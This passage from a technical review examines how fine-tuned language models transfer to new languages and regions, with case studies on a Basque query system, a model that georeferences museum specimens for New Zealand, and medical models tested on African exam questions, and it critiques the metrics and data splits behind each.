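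Results for word familiarity are less encouraging. Psychologists ask people to rate how familiar they find a word, and *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (Conde, Grandury and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a model to predict such ratings in English. Fine-tuning raised the model's rank correlation with human ratings from 0.8 to 0.9. The paper also used a model fine-tuned on English ratings for Spanish, German and Dutch, and reports "gradually deteriorating results". It gives no figures, and the phrase most naturally means that the results got steadily worse from one language to the next. It is also unclear whether the model did worse than it would have without fine-tuning.

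Some deterioration would be unsurprising. Translating a sum changes the wording of the question, and so p(x), but not the answer. Translating a word can change the answer too, because an everyday English word may have a rare Dutch equivalent. Dutch ratings carry information about this that English ratings lack. Conde and colleagues describe a related Spanish study of the age at which people learn words. After fine-tuning on 2,000 human ratings, the model agreed with people as closely as separate sets of human ratings agreed with each other.

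## A query system trained in English and used in the Basque Country

Durangaldea is a rural district in northern Spain where Basque and Spanish are both official languages. In *Querying Structured Data Through Natural Language Using Language Models*, Hontan, Bunea and colleagues (2026) built a system that answers questions about how far the district's residents are from hospitals, supermarkets and pharmacies. They fine-tuned the language model on English questions only. It performed well on places that were not in its training data and on questions in Spanish, Catalan and Galician, but it wrote the correct database query for only 24 of 100 questions in Basque.

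The system is part of FUTURAL, an EU project with six rural pilot areas in different social and cultural settings, according to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects. It uses more than 100,000 records of coordinates and travel times on foot, by bicycle and by car, which the German Aerospace Center compiled.

### From question to answer

The model doesn't have to know any travel times. It writes a call, a line of code that fetches the figure from the database. One example in the training data is the question "What is the nearest hospital from Durango by drive?" The model starts its answer ("The closest hospital you can find is") and then writes:

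`get_closest_distance_time(category="hospital", mode="drive", location="Abadiño, Durango", metric_to_extract="distance")`

A program then pauses the model and runs the call. The database returns a distance of 0.402 kilometres and a time of 0.537, presumably in minutes. The program inserts both numbers into the text, and the model finishes its sentence with "0.402km away".

The model therefore has to pick the right function and fill in four arguments. Three take one of a few fixed English values, such as "hospital" or "drive", while the fourth, the location, could be almost anything.

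Hontan and colleagues wanted the system to run on a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. They chose DeepSeek R1-Distill-8B, a Llama model with eight billion weights that DeepSeek had trained further on the reasoning of a much larger model. They fine-tuned it with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the frozen weights in 4 bits each, so eight billion weights take up about 4 gigabytes instead of the 16 gigabytes they need at the usual 16 bits. Training changed only the weights that QLoRA added, about 10 million of them.

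### Training questions made from templates

Nobody had collected questions about this database, so the researchers generated them. They first listed the combinations of columns that could answer a sensible question, such as location and driving distance in the hospital table. A question about whether the nearest hospital is closer by bike or on foot needs more columns, because it compares two travel modes. For each combination, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 wrote question templates like "What is the nearest [type of place] from [location]?" The researchers then removed invalid and duplicate templates by hand.

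They then filled the templates with 358 places in Durangaldea taken from OpenStreetMap, a public map database, and generated the matching call and answer for each question. Finally, the two language models reworded the questions without changing the place names. This produced 44,849 question-and-answer pairs, or about 125 per place.

As with GLARE, the labels cost very little, because the template that generates a question also determines the right call. But the data contains only the kinds of question that someone thought to write a template for. A resident might ask whether an elderly parent could manage in a certain village without a car. Answering that would take several calls and some judgement about what "manage" means.

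The test questions came from the same process as the training questions. Hontan and colleagues set aside 2,800 of the English pairs and generated 500 questions in other languages. They didn't test the model on new types of question or on questions written by residents. They suggest that the method would suit other databases, but they trained and tested it on only one. The GLARE results suggest that a high score on known templates may not carry over to new ones.

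### The scores

The main measure was exact match, which counts a call as correct only if it is identical to the reference call.

| Test | Questions | Exact match (%) | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded English questions, familiar places | 500 | 94.2 | 0.99 |
| English questions, unseen places | 500 | 89.0 | 0.99 |
| All held-out English questions | 2,800 | 85.0 | 0.97 |
| Galician | 100 | 93.0 | 0.99 |
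| Catalan | 100 | 86.0 | 0.98 |
| Spanish | 100 | 81.0 | 0.97 |
| French | 100 | 64.0 | 0.95 |
| Basque | 100 | 24.0 | 0.81 |

The paper gives an overall score of 80 per cent for the 3,300 questions, but these rows imply 82.7 per cent, with 2,380 correct calls in English and 348 in the other languages. Hontan and colleagues also call the change of language the main source of lost accuracy. The error rate was higher in the other languages, but English accounts for 420 of the 572 wrong calls because most of the questions were in English.

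The source of those 420 errors is unclear. Judging by the totals, the 2,800 English questions seem to include the two special tests of 500 questions each. If so, the system got only about 81 per cent of the remaining 1,800 right, a lower share than for questions about unseen places. Those 1,800 questions may have come from harder templates.

Galician's score of 93 per cent probably reflects an easier mix of questions than in the English test, since the model is unlikely to read Galician better than English. With 100 questions per language, the order of Galician, Catalan and Spanish is also uncertain, although chance can't explain the Basque result. The table does show that English fine-tuning transferred well to Galician, Catalan and Spanish.

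### Copying a place name

The result for unseen places is weak evidence of geographical generalisation, because the task requires very little geography. When a query names a village missing from the training data, the model only has to copy the name into the location argument, which it could do without knowing whether the village is in Spain. The application then looks up the coordinates with a map service, and the database supplies the distance. Fernando and colleagues' specimen model, by contrast, has to produce the coordinates itself.

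In the example, the question mentions only "Durango", but the call contains "Abadiño, Durango". Abadiño is a neighbouring town. A model could not reliably add such a detail for a place absent from its training data, so the score of 89 per cent suggests that most of the test questions gave the name in full, whereas real users may well leave part of it out.

All the places were also in one district of about 240 square kilometres. Copying should work just as well in another region if its map service and database accept names in the same form, but nobody has tried it with this model.

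### How a wrong call scores 0.90

Hontan and colleagues also report BLEU-4, the version of the translation metric BLEU that counts runs of up to four tokens. If p_n is the share of the output's n-token runs that also occur in the reference, the score is:

$$\text{BLEU-4} = BP \times (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

BP is a penalty for output that is too short. Suppose the model writes "walk" instead of "drive" in the hospital call and gets everything else right. If every word and punctuation mark counts as a token, the call has 28 tokens, and the mistake spoils one single token, two pairs, three triples and four runs of four:

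$$\left(\tfrac{27}{28}\times\tfrac{25}{27}\times\tfrac{23}{26}\times\tfrac{21}{25}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.90$$

The user asked about driving and gets the walking distance, yet the call scores 0.90. Most of the text in a call hardly varies between questions, so the model gets credit for brackets, quotation marks and argument names that it would almost never get wrong.

This is why Basque's BLEU-4 of 0.81 looks tolerable even though 76 of the 100 calls failed to match. Even if the 24 matching calls all scored 1, the other 76 must have averaged 0.75. In French, more than a third of the calls were wrong and BLEU-4 was still 0.95. ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of tokens that the output and the reference share in the same order, fell further for Basque, to 0.71, but has the same weakness. Hontan and colleagues take the high scores as a sign that the wrong calls usually keep the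 right structure and most of the content. That is true, but a mostly correct call still won't get the right answer from the database.

Exact match, by contrast, is too strict. It rejects a call whose arguments are correct but in a different order, although order normally makes no difference when each argument has a name. The share of Basque calls that would have worked may therefore be higher than 24 per cent. Running each call and comparing the returned value with the right one would show whether it is, and would require nothing extra because the database already exists.

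A more detailed score could also show what went wrong. In *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language*, Chauhan, Butler and colleagues (2026) check in turn whether the model detected that a call was needed, chose the right function, included every required argument, wrote the values in the right language and produced a fully correct call. They were studying calls that are correct except that a value is in the wrong language, such as a dish named in English in a Spanish food order.

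Copying words from the question makes unseen places easy to handle in English, but it could be part of the problem in Durangaldea, where the database expects "hospital" and a Basque question contains "ospitale". *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) describes models making this mistake by copying a word in the user's language into a tool that accepts only English. Place names could cause trouble too, because Basque adds endings to them. "From Durango" is "Durangotik", and a model that copies the whole word will search for a place that isn't on the map. Without a breakdown of the 76 errors, it remains a guess that copying contributed to them.

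### How much Basque the model knew already

Hontan and colleagues attribute the Basque result to the small amount of Basque in pretraining data. Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025) note in *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* that Basque is roughly a thousandth as present as English in Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. But the amount of text can't be the whole explanation, because French is far more common online than Galician or Catalan, yet its score was more than 20 points lower than either of theirs.

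Two other studies tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Hontan and colleagues say underlies DeepSeek's version. Sainz and colleagues gave it five worked examples before each question. On a multiple-choice reading test it scored 73.9 per cent in Basque, 87.9 in Spanish and 92.7 in English. On school mathematics it scored 45.6, 78.8 and 87.2. Couto Seller, Sanz Torres and colleagues (2025) used the same reading test without worked examples in *Evaluating Compact LLMs for Zero-Shot Iberian Language Tasks on End-User Devices*. The model scored 69.0 in Spanish, 64.6 in Galician, 63.8 in Catalan and 43.2 in Basque, on a test where guessing would score 25. They point out that Basque has no known relatives, so a model can't draw on similar languages as it can for Catalan or Galician.

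So the model's Basque was already weak before fine-tuning on travel times, and that weakness may be enough to explain its score of 24. A call has four arguments, and if the model got each one right 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the whole call would be right 0.7⁴ = 24 per cent of the time. For Spanish, 95 per cent per argument would give 81. This is a simplification, since errors tend to occur together, but it shows how a moderate weakness in a language can lead to a very low score when every argument has to be right.

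DeepSeek's extra training could also have hurt performance. Couto Seller and colleagues found that a different DeepSeek model, built on Qwen, scored 29.3 on the Basque reading test, compared with 46.2 for an ordinary Qwen model of the same size. The two models had different starting points, so this is only weak evidence.

Llama's pretraining, DeepSeek's reasoning training and the English fine-tuning are therefore all possible causes of the loss. Hontan and colleagues didn't test the model's Basque before fine-tuning it, so their result can't show how much of the loss, if any, fine-tuning caused. Running the same 100 questions through the original model wouldn't be enough, because Hontan and colleagues found that small models often write invalid calls when given only instructions. The original model would probably fail in every language, as the untuned Gemma model did on GLARE. Giving the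 model the Basque reading test before and after fine-tuning would avoid that problem. Fine-tuning several starting models on the same data would also help. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) does this for a different task, judging text, with a DeepSeek-distilled Llama model, the ordinary Llama model and Latxa, a Llama model adapted to Basque.

### Adding the missing language

An experiment in Arabic comes closer to separating these causes. Ersoy, Altinisik and colleagues (2025), in *Tool Calling for Arabic LLMs*, fine-tuned one copy of a nine-billion-weight base model on English calls and another on Arabic translations of them. On Arabic questions that needed familiar tools, both versions almost always chose the right tool but made more mistakes in the arguments. On one test set, the English-trained version got the whole call right 61 per cent of the time and the Arabic-trained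 version 75 per cent. On a set of eight tools missing from the training data, the figures were 45 and 77 per cent.

The researchers also read a sample of 249 wrong calls from all their experiments. In the Arabic tests, 53 per cent of the errors were values in the wrong language. Across both languages, half of the errors were rewordings of the expected value, and only 7 per cent were plainly wrong values. Some of the reworded values would work in practice. A search tool may accept a reworded question, but the Durangaldea database would not accept a reworded category.

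Arabic training had little effect on the English results, so local data looks like a good remedy here. Basque might need more of it than Arabic did, because Ersoy and colleagues started from a model built for Arabic. Sainz and colleagues improved Llama's Basque by training it on 4.3 million Basque documents and on instructions in English and Basque. Its reading score rose from 73.9 to 83.0 per cent, but its score on Spanish mathematics fell from 78.8 to 72.8. The training took about 2,300 hours of computing on data-centre graphics processors, whereas each pass through the Durangaldea data took several hours on one consumer card.

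Basque templates would be a much cheaper first attempt. A Basque speaker could translate and check the existing ones, and a program could fill in the 358 places as before. The program would have to attach the right ending to each name, which depends on the name's last sound. The correct calls would not change.

### Prompting a larger model instead

Hontan and colleagues also tested four large general models without fine-tuning them, giving each a description of the database and its functions. On the 500 reworded English questions, Grok got 97 per cent right, GPT-4 and DeepSeek R1 each got 97.2, and Gemini got 98. The fine-tuned model got 94.2 per cent, its best result on any of the tests. It made 29 mistakes, while the large models each made between 10 and 15.

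Accuracy in English is therefore no reason to fine-tune here. The argument for fine-tuning is that the system can run on cheap hardware, with no fees to an outside company and no questions sent off site. The system responds in a little over three seconds, and the model spends nearly all of that time writing its answer.

Fine-tuning makes a much bigger difference for a small model. Ersoy and colleagues tested a Qwen model with seven billion weights before and after fine-tuning it on Arabic and English examples of the tools it would have to use. The share of fully correct calls for the eight tools rose from 64 to 95 per cent in Arabic and from 74 to 98 per cent in English. The test questions came from the same generator as the training questions, so real users would probably see a smaller gain.

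Nobody has tested the large models on the Basque questions. Their general Basque is much better than Llama's. Sainz and colleagues report scores on the reading test of 92.9 per cent for GPT-4o and 94.2 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But a high score for English calls may not carry over to Basque. In *SEATauBench* (2026), a test of AI agents in Southeast Asian languages, two prompted models completed an average of 68 per cent of tasks when all the tool descriptions were in English and 55 per cent when the descriptions were in a mixture of five languages. In Durangaldea only the questions would change language and the descriptions would stay in English, which may be easier. The 100 Basque questions already exist, so testing a large model on them would take an afternoon, and it would show whether fine-tuning or paying for a bigger model serves a Basque speaker better.

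## Museum specimens: a model trained on Australia and tested on New Zealand

The Durangaldea model could handle an unfamiliar village by copying its name, which a map service then located. Fernando and colleagues gave their specimen model no map, so it had to generate the coordinates itself. After fine-tuning on 20,697 Australian records, it placed only 2.3 per cent of New Zealand specimens within 10 kilometres of the correct location. Adding 4,063 New Zealand records raised this to 48.6 per cent, but training on 5,000 New Zealand records alone worked equally well.

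### From a collector's note to coordinates

Georeferencing means turning a description of a place into coordinates. One collector in New Zealand found a fungus about 10 km north of Lake Wanaka, 1 km north of the town of Makarora and near Pipson Creek. To map it by hand, someone has to locate the lake and the town, measure the distances and use the creek to find the exact spot, which takes at least five minutes.

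Automatic tools usually start from a gazetteer, a list of place names with their coordinates. Fernando and colleagues built a simple tool of this kind for comparison. It looks up every place name in the note, finds the tightest cluster of results and returns the average position, ignoring phrases like "10 km north of". They also tested GEOLocate, a tool from the early 2000s that many museums still use. It has rules for distances and directions, and its developers designed it mainly for the United States, Canada and Mexico.

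The language model was Mistral 7B, an open base model that had done better in early trials than Llama and Gemma models of similar size. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy for each region with QLoRA. They measured each error as the distance over the Earth's surface between the predicted point (φ₁, λ₁) and the recorded one (φ₂, λ₂), where φ is latitude, λ is longitude and R is the Earth's radius:

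$$d = 2R\arcsin\sqrt{\sin^2\frac{\varphi_1-\varphi_2}{2}+\cos\varphi_1\cos\varphi_2\sin^2\frac{\lambda_1-\lambda_2}{2}}$$

Training only makes the correct next token more probable and doesn't use this formula, even though some digits matter far more than others. A wrong digit in the third decimal place of a latitude moves a specimen by between 111 metres and a kilometre. Near Nelson in New Zealand, writing a longitude of 153 degrees instead of 173 moves it by about 1,670 kilometres.

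A few mistakes of that size can dominate the mean error. The New Zealand model had a mean error of 42 km but a median of 3.55 km, so the share of specimens within 10 km is a better guide to typical performance than the mean.

### Where local training won and lost

| Region | Records | Fine-tuned model (% within 10 km) | GEOLocate (% within 10 km) | Fine-tuned model's median error (km) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
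| New Zealand | 29,024 | 70.43 | 45.39 | 3.55 |
| Australia | 29,566 | 53.82 | 41.89 | 8.52 |
| Victoria (Australia) | 29,568 | 81.76 | 48.82 | 2.94 |
| United States | 29,566 | 35.24 | 56.40 | 19.18 |
| New York | 20,962 | 84.89 | 55.73 | 0.083 |
| California | 12,441 | 66.26 | 50.78 | 4.17 |
| Mexico | 32,116 | 75.82 | 29.85 | 0.89 |

Fine-tuning outperformed GEOLocate everywhere except in the United States as a whole, where it did much worse. Fernando and colleagues attribute this to the low density of records. If the training records were evenly spread, New Zealand would have one for every 13 square kilometres and the United States one for about every 475.

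To test this explanation, they increased the American dataset to about 150,000 records and trained on 70 per cent of them, or around 105,000. The share of specimens placed within 10 km rose to 61 per cent, slightly better than GEOLocate, an old tool that needs no labels. But GEOLocate still placed more specimens within 1 km (about 27 per cent, compared with 18) and had a slightly smaller median error, so the model only roughly matched it overall.

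Average density can't fully explain the difference in error. The Mexican model had about as many training records per square kilometre as the larger American one, yet its median error was 0.89 km compared with 5.91 km. The Mexican specimens may have come from a smaller number of heavily visited sites.

### The comparison with GPT-5

The researchers also gave 500 of the New Zealand test notes to general OpenAI models. GPT-5 placed at best 59.4 per cent within 10 km of the correct location, compared with 71 per cent for the fine-tuned model. It placed 10 per cent within 1 km, compared with 31 per cent for the fine-tuned model. The general models made fewer very large errors when the prompt named the country and district, and GPT-4o's mean error was then 45 km, compared with 52 km for the fine-tuned model.

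This comparison probably understates what GPT-5 could do. The fine-tuned model always received the country and district, but GPT-5 scored best with a prompt that included neither and told it to think step by step. With a prompt that included both but didn't call for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5 scored 57.4 per cent and its mean error fell from 159 to 51 km. Fernando and colleagues report no result for a prompt that combined the country and district with step-by-step reasoning.

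The comparison is also old. The researchers consulted OpenAI's pages on these models on 29 September 2025, and much stronger models have come out since. Nobody appears to have published the same test with a newer model. *Georeferencing Non-Gazetteered Place Names using Biological Specimen Records* (Fernando, Ranathunga and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.1, but for the reverse task of locating a place from specimens whose coordinates are known.

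For a museum with no labels, a general model is a strong baseline. In *Using large language models to address the bottleneck of georeferencing*, Xie, Park and colleagues tested georeferencing methods on 5,000 plant records from around the world. After they left out each method's worst 5 per cent of results, the median error was 9.7 km for GPT-4o, 18.2 km for simply giving the centre of the county, and 23.4 km for GEOLocate. GPT-4o cost about 10 cents per 100 records.

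In New Zealand, the fine-tuned model needed thousands of local labels to do better than that. With 5,000 training records it placed 48.5 per cent of specimens within 10 km, worse than GPT-4o's best result of 54.8 per cent. With 10,000 it reached 60.8 per cent, barely ahead of GPT-5.

### Twenty thousand Australian records

To test transfer, Fernando and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of Australian and New Zealand data, then tested them on the New Zealand records. They separately measured the effect of using fewer New Zealand records. The table combines both sets of results.

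| Australian training records | New Zealand training records | Within 10 km (%) | Within 1 km (%) | Median error (km) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.23 | 0.48 | 49.78 |
| 20,697 | 0 | 2.30 | 0.50 | 1,706 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 24.42 | 2.07 | 23.8 |
| 20,697 | 4,063 | 48.56 | 8.10 | 10.39 |
| 0 | 5,000 | 48.51 | 8.16 | 10.53 |
| 10,348 | 10,158 | 62.83 | 15.18 | 5.71 |
| 0 | 10,000 | 60.76 | 15.37 | 6.15 |
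| 0 | 20,318 | 70.43 | 25.36 | 3.55 |
| 4,139 | 20,318 | 70.89 | 26.07 | 3.41 |

Training on Australia alone made the model worse than no training at all. The fall from 5.23 to 2.30 per cent is small, but the median error rose from 50 to 1,706 km. (The figures for the untrained model also appear in the 500-record comparison, so it is unclear which test records they come from. The difference in median error is too large for that to matter much.)

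An error of 1,706 km is roughly the distance from Tasmania to the far south of New Zealand. The model probably often answered with Australian coordinates even though the prompt named New Zealand, but the researchers don't report where the wrong points fell. This is plausible because the model learned from thousands of training examples to begin a longitude with digits that are wrong for every place in New Zealand. Mainland Australia lies between about 113 and 154 degrees east, and New Zealand's main islands lie between about 166 and 179.

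The usual generalisation gap understates this failure, because New Zealand was the easier country. A locally trained model scored 53.82 per cent in Australia and 70.43 in New Zealand. Using the formula from Calderon and colleagues, the gap is

$$53.8 - 2.3 = (53.8 - 70.4) + (70.4 - 2.3)$$

The raw gap is about 51.5 points, but crossing the Tasman Sea cost 68.

Fernando and colleagues conclude that modest amounts of local data can markedly improve transfer. Adding New Zealand records to the Australian ones raised the result from 2.30 to 48.56 per cent, but 5,000 New Zealand records alone gave 48.51 per cent. The 20,697 Australian records did about as much good as the 937 extra New Zealand ones, or 22 Australian records for each New Zealand record. In the next pair of results, 10,348 Australian records and 158 extra New Zealand ones added two points. With the full New Zealand training set,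 the extra Australian data added half a point, which could easily be chance. Each figure apparently comes from a single training run, tested on about 4,350 records.

A museum with a fixed budget would do much better to label local specimens than to collect foreign ones. Training on just 1,000 New Zealand records gave ten times the accuracy of training on all the Australian data.

### The same country in other collections

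New Zealand records come from a different place and a different institution than Australian ones, and their collectors may write in a different style. To see how much the archive mattered, Fernando and colleagues took the model trained on New Zealand's Allan Herbarium and tested it on 5,000 records sampled from the country's arthropod collection and forestry herbarium.

The mean errors were 23.2 km for the arthropods and 43.4 km for the forestry specimens, compared with 42 km for the original herbarium. The median errors were at most 7.99 km, a little over twice the original median. Changing collections may therefore have reduced precision somewhat, but the loss is trivial compared with 1,706 km. A model trained on plants and fungi could locate insect specimens from the same country, so the main obstacle in the Australian experiment was the change of country rather than the change of collection.

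Moving from Australia to New Zealand is mostly a covariate shift, because the place names in the notes change but the correct location of a name such as Makarora doesn't depend on the training data. However, the model has to learn the positions of thousands of places, and Australian notes contain almost no information about the ones in New Zealand. The model can still use what it learned about the meaning of "10 km north of", but only if it knows the position of the place the phrase refers to.

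### What the Mexican result shows

The model did well on the Spanish-language Mexican records after training on about 22,500 such records. This shows that the method works in Spanish when Spanish training records are available. It does not show transfer from English, although Fernando and colleagues take it as evidence that their method generalises to other languages.

A test of language transfer would have to keep the place fixed. The researchers could translate the Mexican test notes into English, leave the place names alone and run them through the same model. Any difference in performance between the two versions would come from the language (or from bad translation), not from unfamiliar geography.

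### Neighbouring sites in training and test data

The in-region scores may also partly reflect how the researchers split the records. Fernando and colleagues, who used the same New Zealand herbarium in their 2026 work, explain that collectors tend to follow a route and take many specimens in a small area. They found records with identical coordinates and slightly different wording. For example, one collector's note from Campbell Island mentions a footpath to the weather station's hostel, and another note for the same point mentions a concrete pad at its base.

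For the fine-tuning study, they removed duplicate descriptions but do not report removing such near-duplicates. They then put a random 70 per cent of the records in the training set. If a test specimen has one neighbour from the same site, that neighbour has a 70 per cent chance of being in the training data. With three neighbours, the chance that at least one is there rises to 97 per cent. The model could then get the test note right by recognising a name from training and repeating its coordinates.

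The New York result makes this look likely, because half of the predictions were within 83 metres, which would be hard to achieve by working out distances from a written description. It would also explain why dense records help, since a denser training set is more likely to include a specimen from the same site.

The researchers also repeated the New Zealand experiment five times, each time testing on a different fifth of the records. The overall median error was 2.95 km, and they took the consistency across runs as evidence that the model generalises reliably to unseen data. But random fifths have the same problem as a single random split, since neighbouring sites can still end up in both the training and test data.

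The researchers offer some evidence that the model does more than match names. It placed 77 per cent of specimens within 10 km when the note had over 120 characters, compared with 49 per cent when it had under 30. Longer notes contain more distances and directions, but they also contain more place names. The researchers then deleted the distances from 59 notes, and accuracy fell slightly. This small fall is hard to interpret because deleting "200 metres" from a note about a stream barely changes the location, while deleting "30 miles" from one about Auckland should change it a lot.

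A stricter test would divide the map into squares and put all the records from each square in either the training set or the test set. The result would probably lie between 2 and 70 per cent. A random split is still the right test for museums whose unmapped specimens come from the same sites as their mapped ones, because they need a model that recognises familiar sites.

### A point with no margin of error

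The model returns one pair of coordinates with no estimate of the possible error. The point-radius method includes a circle of uncertainty, which lets biologists discard vague records before mapping a species' range. This model's output doesn't distinguish a prediction that is 20 metres off from one that is hundreds of kilometres off, such as its prediction for a Mojave Desert specimen, which was off by 916 km.

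Fernando and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest several remedies, but they tested none of them. These include using the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens, or asking it the same question repeatedly and measuring how much the answers vary.

Some of the model's apparent errors may be mistakes in the recorded coordinates used as labels. The researchers cite a 2007 estimate that 83 per cent of records in the biodiversity database have accurate coordinates.

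### Looking the places up

If the model does poorly on New Zealand specimens because it doesn't know the local geography, a gazetteer could supply that knowledge. Fernando and colleagues propose letting the model consult one while it works. They haven't reported testing this on a model trained on Australia and applied to New Zealand, though such a test would need no new labels.

In *Coordinates from Context*, Masis and O'Connor (2025) tested the idea on 1,000 Wikipedia descriptions of places around the world. Each description located an unnamed place in relation to others, and the model had to draw a rectangle around it. They fine-tuned a Llama model with eight billion weights on about 13,000 examples and varied the information it received.

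| Input | Average error (km) | Overlap with the true rectangle (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 88.9 | 0.110 |
| Description and correct coordinates of the places mentioned | 28.0 | 0.208 |
| Description and coordinates from Google Maps | 152.2 | 0.196 |

Correct coordinates cut the average error by more than two-thirds. Coordinates from a real map service nearly doubled the overlap but increased the average error. The most likely reason is that most lookups helped, but a few found a place with the same name in another part of the world. Even correct coordinates raised the average error of an untuned Llama model with 405 billion weights from 69 to 92 km. Models often drew their rectangle around all the points supplied, including irrelevant ones.

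*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Geolocating Colonial Virginia Land Grants* (Mioduski, 2025) also describes errors that cascaded after a map service returned the wrong place. Asking the model to specify the place more precisely may not prevent this. *Should We Ask an LLM?* (Welscher, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models on identifying the country, state and county of each place in a set of news stories. The best F1 score fell from 0.99 for countries to 0.87 for counties, so the model could supply a wrong county and cause another wrong lookup. Museum records often avoid this problem because they already name the province.

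Gazetteers also have gaps. Fernando and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 2 per cent of New Zealand descriptions refer to a place missing from three gazetteers, typically an old farm, school or survey point. They expect the share to be higher in countries with poorer maps. A missing name can produce a wrong location if the software picks the nearest match instead of returning nothing. In *Mordecai 3*, Halterman (2023) trained a system to choose a gazetteer entry or reject them all. When the right entry was absent, the system correctly rejected the others in 40 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset. Halterman left the underlying language model's weights unchanged, partly so that the model wouldn't learn features peculiar to the places in the training data.

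Nearby specimens can sometimes fill the gaps. If a specimen with known coordinates came from one mile south-east of a survey point, the point must be about one mile north-west of the specimen. Fernando and colleagues tested this on 365 places with known positions, using at least three notes for each. A statistical method had a median error of 1.43 km. GPT-5.1's was 1.80 km, even though the researchers had replaced each place's name so that the model couldn't recall its position. General models can evidently do much of the spatial reasoning when given coordinates, but this method again depends on local records.

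The Smithsonian's natural history museum is developing a system that divides the work in this way. According to OSGeo's *Georeferencing Natural History Collections at Scale* (2026), the developers found that several leading models gave inconsistent and often biased coordinates when they did the whole job. In the new system, a language model only interprets the note, gazetteers supply the positions, and ordinary software calculates the area where the specimen could have come from. The developers haven't published accuracy figures, but the system produces a circle of uncertainty where possible and passes notes it can't resolve to a person.

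## Medical models on exam questions from African countries

AfriMed-QA is a set of 15,275 medical questions in English, nearly all from African countries. Olatunji and colleagues tested 30 language models on it. Most scored lower than on questions from the US medical licensing exam, and models fine-tuned for medicine generally did worse than general models of similar size. The medical models that scored below their base models on African questions were even further below them on American ones, so the detailed scores don't support the explanation that medical fine-tuning teaches American medicine, which then fails in Africa.

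### Who wrote the questions

The questions came from 621 contributors at over 60 medical schools in 16 countries and cover 32 specialties. Thirteen of the countries are African. The other three (the Philippines, the United States and Australia) supplied 369 questions. About two-thirds of the set are questions a patient might ask, which have no single right answer.

The comparison with the US exam uses a smaller part, 3,910 multiple-choice questions from professors at medical schools in five countries. Ghana and Nigeria supplied three-quarters of these and South Africa only 54. Contributors had instructions to use African sources and avoid preparation material for the US exam. A team of clinicians checked their work against standard references and admitted only contributors whose ratings were at least 80 per cent positive.

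### Scores on American and African questions

The American questions came from MedQA, whose test set has 1,273 questions in the style of the licensing exam. OpenBioLLM and JSL MedLlama are medical versions of Llama 3.

| Model | Type | American questions (% correct) | African questions (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | General | 88.1 | 79.3 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | General | 78.1 | 73.8 |
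| OpenBioLLM 70B | Medical | 58.6 | 66.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | General | 62.7 | 61.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | General | 49.7 | 47.2 |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | Medical | 46.7 | 45.0 |
| JSL MedLlama 8B | Medical | 60.7 | 57.3 |

GPT-4o scored highest on both sets, but it did 8.86 points worse on the African questions, an unusually large drop. Of the 29 models tested on both sets, 21 did worse on the African questions and eight did better. The median change was a loss of 1.6 points. For a model that gets about 60 per cent right, a difference of up to three points could be due to chance.

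OpenBioLLM 70B, which was built from Llama 3 70B Instruct, scored 7 points below that model on African questions and 19 points below it on American ones. The smaller OpenBioLLM trailed Llama 3 8B by 2 points on African questions and 3 on American ones. Olatunji and colleagues suggest that medical models may have overfitted to the peculiarities of their training data, or that the open medical models they tested were too small. If overfitting to American medicine were the main problem, the medical models should have trailed by more on the African questions than on the American ones, but they trailed by less.

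OpenBioLLM 70B's reported 66.6 per cent on the African questions is uncertain, though, because its published scores for each country imply about 59 per cent. The gap between it and Llama would then be 15 points, still smaller than on the American questions.

JSL MedLlama beat Llama 3 8B by 11 points on American questions and 10 on African ones, so nearly all the gain carried over. Some of that gain may have come from learning how to give an answer, as with the mathematics models, rather than from learning medicine. Llama 3 8B had no training in following instructions, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a general model with such training, scored higher than JSL MedLlama on both sets of questions.

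### What changes when the language stays the same

Medicine varies between regions in ways that could affect an exam. Olatunji and colleagues note that cancer patients often see a doctor much later than in Western countries, which changes how the doctor should manage the first visit. The best treatment depends on which drugs and diagnostic equipment a hospital has. Skin lesions look different on dark skin, and vaccination schedules vary. Mercy Asiedu, a senior author of the study, writes in a 2025 summary for Google Research that drug names and screening recommendations also vary.

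Differences in how common diseases are can change the right answer even when the symptoms are identical. For symptoms s, the odds of malaria against influenza are

$$\frac{P(\text{malaria}\mid s)}{P(\text{flu}\mid s)} = \frac{P(s\mid \text{malaria})}{P(s\mid \text{flu})}\times\frac{P(\text{malaria})}{P(\text{flu})}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the symptoms are three times as common in flu patients as in malaria patients. In a region where malaria is 12 times as common as flu, a patient with these symptoms is four times as likely to have malaria as flu. In a region where flu is 1,000 times as common as malaria, the patient is 3,000 times as likely to have flu. The more likely diagnosis for the same symptoms changes with the region, which is a concept shift, so the question has to indicate where the patient lives or has travelled.

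Many of the questions don't depend on the region, however. One sample question asks which disease the parasite *Trypanosoma brucei* causes through the bite of the tsetse fly. The disease, sleeping sickness, occurs in Africa, but the answer is the same in any textbook. Another question describes a woman with muscle weakness, abnormal blood tests and HIV, whose diagnosis would be the same outside Africa.

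The researchers also had clinicians rate answers to multiple-choice questions without knowing who or what had written them. The clinicians scored each answer for correctness from 1 to 5 and rated how far the question required African expertise. For GPT-4o, they scored the need for African expertise above the minimum in only 370 of 1,884 ratings (20 per cent).

Ten models had more than 100 ratings of this kind. Seven of them scored slightly higher for correctness on the questions that needed African expertise than on all questions together. Claude 3 Sonnet fell the most, from 4.69 to 4.60. Average marks were close to 5, so the scale may have missed real differences, but there is no sign in these ratings that local knowledge was the main difficulty.

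### Other reasons for the lower scores

The African questions usually had more answers to choose from. MedQA offers four options, but 91 per cent of the 3,000 African questions for which Olatunji and colleagues list the number of options had five. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest, its score with n options is

$$k + \frac{1-k}{n}$$

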